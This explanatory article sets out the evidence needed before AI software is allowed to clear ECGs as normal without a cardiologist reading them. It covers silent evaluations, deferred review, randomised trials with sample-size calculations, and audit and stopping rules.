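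Another option is to show doctors how certain the software is. Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested this in *SPICED-ACS* by asking 91 clinicians whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. On most of the ECGs, the researchers included a randomly generated percentage for the software's certainty of a STEMI. They conclude that showing the percentage improved accuracy, but by their own counts, 73.7% of readings were correct with a percentage and 79.0% without one. When the percentage was high, accuracy was only about 65%.

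That fall may have occurred because the ECGs shown with high percentages were harder, rather than because the percentages misled people. The number of readings at each level suggests that every participant saw the same nine or so ECGs with a high percentage. The percentages were also random, so the results don't show what would happen with well-calibrated ones.

Offering several possible diagnoses looked more promising in a Brno study, where doctors did better with four suggestions than with none. But one of the four was always correct, which isn't guaranteed with real software, and the doctors had already read each ECG twice.

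A second doctor could also settle disagreements between the first doctor and the AI. None of these studies tested that on ECGs, but a calculation shows how it could reduce errors. Suppose the first doctor and the AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Among 1,000 ECGs, they would disagree on 180 and both be wrong on 10. If the second doctor settled the 180 with 90% accuracy, 18 of them would still be wrong. With the 10 shared errors, that makes 28, compared with 100 for the first doctor alone.

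The real gain would be smaller, because doctors and networks tend to struggle with the same noisy or subtle tracings. It would shrink further if the first doctor saw the AI's label before reading the ECG, since a doctor who adopts the AI's mistake leaves no disagreement to settle.

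## What evidence should come before ECGs go unread?

Before a service stops having doctors check normal ECGs, it needs to show that patients fare at least as well without the check. The software doesn't have to be flawless, because doctors miss some of its errors and introduce others. Four kinds of study could provide this evidence, and the riskier ones should start only after the safer ones have gone well.

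| Study | Who reads an ECG that the software calls normal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ECGs from other hospitals | A cardiologist has already read it | Which diseases and ECG machines the software handles badly | How it copes with live recordings |
| Silent evaluation | A cardiologist, as usual | How often it would clear a major abnormality in ordinary use | How staff behave when they see its label |
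| Deferred review | A cardiologist, some hours later | Whether the label changes care, and what harm the wait does | What happens when no reading follows |
| Randomised trial of clearing | Nobody, for half of the patients | Whether patients do worse | Harms too rare for a trial of that size |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar order for software that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs, but it doesn't include deferred review. ECG services can add that step because a cardiologist can still read a recording the next day.

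### Stored ECGs

Most of the 108 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) used past ECGs from a public collection or a single hospital. Many had no external test or did not fully report calibration.

Models usually lose accuracy at a new hospital. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which accuracy fell in 81% of outside tests of radiology models. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for an ECG network that predicts death. Its AUC was 0.89 in the developers' own patients, 0.86 in a second group and about 0.69 in two Brazilian collections. The Brazilian tests covered two and five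 years instead of one, which may explain part of the drop.

Stored ECGs are most useful for testing rare emergencies, because researchers can gather cases from years of archives. Suppose software clears none of 300 ECGs with high-grade AV block. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it clears at most about 1% of such ECGs. If one ECG in 500 shows this block, the software would wrongly clear at most about two such ECGs per 100,000 recordings. At the same rate, a silent evaluation of 30,000 ECGs would include only about 60 cases. Researchers should also search the archive by final diagnosis, since a search by ECG report finds only the cases that a reader recognised.

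### What counts as a major miss

Before the silent evaluation starts, the service should list the abnormalities that count as major misses and set the highest rate of such misses it will accept. The list might include heart attacks, ventricular tachycardia, high-grade AV block and very long QT intervals. If the service set the limit afterwards, it could choose one that the software had already met.

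The reference standard should be the reading of a panel of three specialists who did not write the original report and can't see it or the AI's label. The service also needs to know what happened to the patients. It could link each ECG labelled normal to deaths, emergency admissions and new pacemakers over the next 30 days, and to new heart diagnoses over a year. If some records can't be linked, staff could phone a random sample of those patients.

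The same panel should also judge a sample of the ECGs that cardiologists call normal. Allowing the AI one major miss in 1,000 would be too lax if cardiologists miss one in 5,000, and needlessly strict if they miss one in 200. The comparison should also include delays in current care, because a correct reading of a dangerous rhythm may come too late to help if a clinic waits two days for its reports.

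### How many ECGs a silent evaluation needs

If the panel finds no major misses, about 3,000 ECGs that the software would clear are enough to show a rate of major misses below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 are enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the software would clear 30% of recordings, the service has to run it on about 10,000 to get the smaller sample or 100,000 to get the larger one. At one minute per ECG, three specialists who each read all 30,000 would need 1,500 hours in total.

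Good software can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Software with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 3,000 ECGs. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same limit on the miss rate, as the table shows.

| Major misses allowed | ECGs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | ECGs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
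|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 77,500 | 99% |

The service has to choose a row in advance. If it planned for no misses, found one and then kept adding ECGs until the total looked acceptable, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

The software can also do well overall but badly in one group. *Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology* notes that studies have found differences between demographic groups in how well AI reads ECGs. If 150 of the 3,000 ECGs come from people over 85 and the software makes no major miss among them, its true rate of major misses in that group could be as high as 2%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each sex, age band, ethnic group, type of ECG machine and setting, the service would need 3,000 ECGs from each. The same ECG can count towards several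 groups, which reduces the total needed, but some groups will still be too small. The service could start by clearing ECGs only from groups with enough evidence.

A silent evaluation also reveals practical faults, such as missing data, slow results and patients the software wasn't designed for. It can't show whether a "normal" label makes staff less careful, because nobody sees the label. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent evaluation in Britain's National Health Service and counts the absence of this automation bias as a safety advantage. That absence also leaves a gap in the evidence for a service planning to let ECGs go unread. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found no formal guidance for silent evaluations in healthcare.

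### Deferred review

In a study of deferred review, staff would see the "normal" label immediately and a cardiologist would read the ECG within, say, 24 hours. The cardiologist should receive the ECG without its label and mixed with others, so that the label can't influence the reading. The service could then count the major misses, check whether any patient came to harm during the wait, and see how the label affected staff. In Utrecht, doctors who couldn't see DELTAnet's labels consulted a cardiologist for 15% of the patients whose ECGs it had labelled normal. If doctors consulted cardiologists half as often for such patients once they could see the label, they would probably be taking "normal" to describe the patient as well as the tracing.

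Even this study can't fully predict how staff would behave if ECGs went unread, because they may take fewer precautions when they know a cardiologist will read the recording the next day.

### A trial of clearing

The simplest trial would run the software on every ECG and randomise those labelled normal to be read by a cardiologist or left unread. It should randomise only these ECGs, because a cardiologist would read the others in either group, and including them would dilute any difference between the groups.

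Suppose 0.5% of patients whose ECGs the software labels normal die or have an emergency heart admission within 30 days, and the service wants to rule out a rise of 0.1 percentage points. If *p* is the usual rate and *d* the rise, each group needs about 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² patients, or 78,000. The value 1.96 corresponds to at most a 2.5% chance of passing software that causes such a rise, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of passing software that causes none. A service whose software labels 2,000 ECGs normal each day could enrol both groups in 78 days.

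Even a trial of that size could not detect the harm from rare misses. If one major miss in ten leads to a death or emergency admission within 30 days, a miss rate of 0.1% raises the combined rate of these outcomes by only 0.01 percentage points. To rule out a rise that small, the trial would need 7.8 million patients in each group, so the panel's count of misses is still essential. The trial is mainly useful for catching larger harms that nobody thought to list, such as clinics no longer referring breathless patients after a "normal" result.

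A trial that randomises individual patients can't show what cardiologists achieve with the time they save, since that time may benefit patients in both groups. A stepped trial can show this because it randomises whole clinics. They all start with a cardiologist reading every ECG, then switch to clearing at different times, in random order. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises clinics needs more patients. In a simple design without steps, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinic and *ρ* measures how similar their outcomes are. With 500 patients per clinic and a *ρ* of 0.001, that factor is about 1.5. A stepped trial also lasts for months, so the analysis has to separate the effect of clearing from seasonal illness and other changes over time. Alternating days, as in *Real-Time Integration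 of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, would reduce that problem, but time saved on one day could shorten the next day's queue.

### What the existing outcome trials tested

One randomised trial found that an AI alert reduced deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) covered 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan and 39 physicians. In the intervention group, physicians received a warning when a network classified a patient's ECG as showing a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true effect could be very small.

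The alert mainly benefited patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care if their physicians got the warning. About 10% of emergency and ward patients were above the alert threshold, according to the journal's page for the trial. The researchers can't fully explain how the alert prevented deaths, and many of them could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. An alert for weak pumping had no such effect in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, where 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the control group died.

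*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes EAGLE, a primary care trial that randomised 120 care teams to see or not see an AI's results for weak pumping of the heart. The AI flagged about 6% of patients. Among those flagged, doctors diagnosed weak pumping in 19.5% when they could see the AI's result and 14.5% when they couldn't.

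Neither trial tested clearing, because doctors in the AI groups received the AI's result in addition to their usual information and could still find problems the AI missed. In EAGLE, the published percentages imply about 240 new diagnoses in the AI group, but only about 135 were in patients the AI had flagged. Doctors found the other hundred or so, some of them probably mild, in patients it had not flagged. The AI improved care despite missing many cases, but clearing would be unsafe if it missed a similar share of serious cases. The 2025 review by Lin and colleagues lists 11 prospective studies of AI and ECGs, two of them cost analyses of earlier trials, and none removed a reader.

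Breast screening provides the closest precedent for removing a human reading. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, while the control group had the standard two readings, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found after a screening that did not detect them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 and could be as high as 1.18, just under the researchers' preset limit of 1.20. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast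 cancer screening*. ECG researchers could also set a limit in advance and follow patients long enough to find missed disease. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that a test can safely go unread.

### Auditing cleared ECGs

*Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*, an American Heart Association advisory (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025), recommends evaluating AI before, during and after its introduction. According to St. Laurent's summary in *Top Things to Know* (2025), the tool's risk should determine how thoroughly it is evaluated and how often it is monitored. Clearing ECGs without human review would presumably count as high risk, since nobody would routinely see the software's mistakes.

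Many hospitals do less than this even for ordinary tools. The American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey in which 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested it on their own data first, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. It describes testing as least consistent at smaller, rural and non-academic hospitals. These hospitals often have the fewest cardiologists and so the most to gain from letting AI clear ECGs without review.

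Suppose a service clears 2,000 ECGs a day and cardiologists read a random 40 of them (2%). At a major-miss rate of 0.1%, they would find one miss every 25 days on average. If the rate rose to 0.3%, they would find one about every eight days. A few misses close together could be chance, so the service needs a rule, such as raising an alarm after six misses in 65 days (2,600 ECGs read). That rule would detect the rise within 65 days about four times in five. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, it would give a false alarm about once every three and a half years.

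In those 65 days the service would clear 130,000 ECGs. About 390 of them would have major abnormalities, 260 more than at the old rate. Reading a larger share would reveal the problem sooner.

| Share of cleared ECGs read | ECGs read per day | Days to reach 2,600 | Extra major misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 65 | 260 |
| 10% | 200 | 13 | 52 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2.6 | 10 |

A service could therefore begin by reading half of the cleared ECGs and reduce the share over several months. A 2% audit can confirm that a stable system is still stable, but it is too slow to be the only safeguard.

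The auditors will also miss some abnormalities. If they detect 75% of them, collecting the same evidence takes about 87 days instead of 65. They may lose concentration when almost every ECG they see is normal, so the service could mix in ECGs with known abnormalities to keep them alert and measure how many they catch.

Some faults change the share of ECGs that the software labels normal before any auditor finds a missed abnormality. If the software typically labels 2,000 of 6,500 ECGs a day as normal, or 31%, chance alone would usually move the daily share by only about one percentage point. A sudden jump to 36% would suggest a fault, perhaps caused by a new filter setting on the ECG machines. This check needs no cardiologist, but it would not detect a slow decline in accuracy or errors whose effects on the share cancel out.

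### Updates and stopping

Ngwu (2026) argues in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* that new software versions, new ECG machines, and changes in the patients or in how staff use the results should all prompt a fresh assessment. Ngwu also recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor.

A new version of the AI doesn't always require repeating all the earlier studies. The service could run both versions on 30,000 recent ECGs. Suppose the new version would clear 9,000, and the old one would also have cleared 8,700 of those. The old version would also have missed any major abnormality among the 8,700, so the added risk lies in the other 300. If cardiologists read those 300 and find no major abnormality, the true rate among them is at most about 1%. That would add at most about three misses to the 9,000 cleared ECGs,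 or one in 3,000. If that is too many, the service needs a larger comparison. A new type of ECG machine requires a new silent evaluation, because the service has no old recordings from it.

The service should also decide in advance when to stop letting the AI clear ECGs. It could return every ECG to cardiologists after six major misses in a 65-day audit, or after an unexplained jump in the share labelled normal. If even one cleared ECG shows an obvious heart attack, the service should investigate the same day. Ngwu recommends naming someone with the information and authority to pause the software. These rules are sensible but largely untested, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in practice.

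If the service stops letting ECGs go unread, it also needs enough cardiologists to read them. At one minute each, 2,000 ECGs a day would take 33 hours to read. If the service has cut those hours or filled them with other work, it needs a standing agreement with another reading centre before it lets any ECG go unread.
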